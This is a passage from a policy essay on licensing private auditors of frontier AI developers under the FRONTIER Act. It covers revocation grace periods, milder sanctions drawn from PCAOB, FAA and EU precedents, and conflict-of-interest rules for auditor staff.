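The FRONTIER Act gives no grace period to a developer whose IVO loses its licence. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, a blameless developer that went five months without an IVO could in principle owe about $150 million. The under secretary could write a grace period into the regulations, and would probably have to before revoking an IVO's licence.

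Europe has already had a shortage of medical device certifiers. When stricter rules took effect in 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under them. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand. These reports would show the under secretary when revocation had become impractical, but they would not increase the number of IVOs. A public testing centre that could take over a failed body's clients for a few months would do more to make the threat of revocation believable.

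### Sanctions short of revocation

Revocation is too drastic a penalty for ordinary carelessness, so a supervisor also needs milder ones. The FRONTIER Act sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, although its regulations could require an IVO to correct its work. Other supervisors have used several penalties short of revocation.

| Sanction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criticism | The PCAOB publishes quality control faults that a firm has not fixed within 12 months | Works only if clients or their customers care |
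| Fine the body | The PCAOB imposed $17.6 million in fines over audits in 2025 | A small body could not pay a fine that matched a serious harm |
| Shorten the licence, as a form of probation | In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of five | Needs staff to follow up |
| Take back part of the work | From 2019 the FAA itself issued the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX; in 2025 it began sharing the task with Boeing again | Government needs its own inspectors |
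| Transfer the clients | EU device certificates can outlast a certifier's approval for a limited time if another certifier takes responsibility | Needs another certifier with spare capacity |

Publication takes few resources, and the PCAOB (2026) used it against one firm in March. Fines depend on who runs the regulator. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) shows that the PCAOB imposed $17.3 million of its 2025 fines before its chair left in July. The PCAOB completed 28 audit cases before then and five in the rest of the year.

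Transferring clients to another body would do most to make revocation practical. The authority could close Birch but let its innocent client keep legal protection for six months, provided Alder agreed to take over and checked the most dangerous systems first. The client whose failings Birch had ignored would lose protection immediately.

This would soften Ball's deterrent, but a milder penalty can deter more if government is more likely to impose it. If losing protection outright would cost a client $500 million and the commission would revoke a licence after only 30% of serious failures, the expected cost of each failure would be $150 million. If a transfer cut the client's loss to $200 million but made the commission willing to act after 90% of serious failures, the expected cost would rise to $180 million.

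### Staff who know the industry

Many of a private body's experts will have worked for developers. Ball's three possible remedies are share sales, a bar on board service and a cap on the proportion of former industry staff.

Requiring staff to sell their shares in client companies is the most clearly justified safeguard, since an auditor should not get richer when a client passes. It may deter some recruits, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell and employees may expect them to rise a great deal. It also does not address friendships, shared beliefs or the hope of returning to a former employer.

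The bar on board service would exclude the least expertise. A board has to hire a chief executive, approve a budget and deal with conflicts of interest, and people from universities, insurance or aviation safety could do that well. But the board does not run the tests, so the bar would not affect the auditors themselves.

The cap is the hardest rule to reconcile with the small pool of experts. Suppose Birch needs 40 technical staff, and 25 of the jobs require experience of frontier development. A cap of 50% would let it fill only 20 of those 25 jobs with people who have that experience. Subcontracting would not solve this under the FRONTIER Act, because subcontractors have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest. A cap also gives everyone equal weight regardless of influence, although one lead auditor who used to work for the client matters more than ten junior testers who used to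 work for its rivals.

A simpler rule would stop people from auditing a company they had recently left. If Birch had two clients, someone who had left the first could audit the second. The rule would be harder to follow in a specialist body with only one client, which is another reason to be wary of very narrow specialists.

Ball's three remedies all concern where staff used to work, but where they hope to work next also matters. After poor inspection results, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One of the leaks came from a PCAOB employee who was seeking a job at KPMG. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. None of Ball's remedies would have prevented the leaks. California's ban on auditors negotiating for jobs with companies they are auditing comes closer to doing so, though an auditor could still be lenient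 and apply for a job after the audit. Requiring a year of paid leave before joining a client would be a stronger protection, and would deter fewer recruits than a year of unpaid leave.

Supervisors draw on the same pool of experts as the bodies they supervise. The PCAOB's chair and the chair's chief of staff came from EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' challenges to inspection findings. EY also had the largest fall in deficiencies among the Big Four. Kramer does not allege that any of the three acted improperly, but asks whether they stayed out of decisions about their former firm. According to Accounting Today, the PCAOB also has a fellowship through which practising auditors share their expertise with its staff. This is a sensible way to keep up with the industry, and an AI licensing authority would probably need something similar. The authority could publish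 the name of every official who stepped aside from a decision and the reason, at almost no cost and without excluding any experts.
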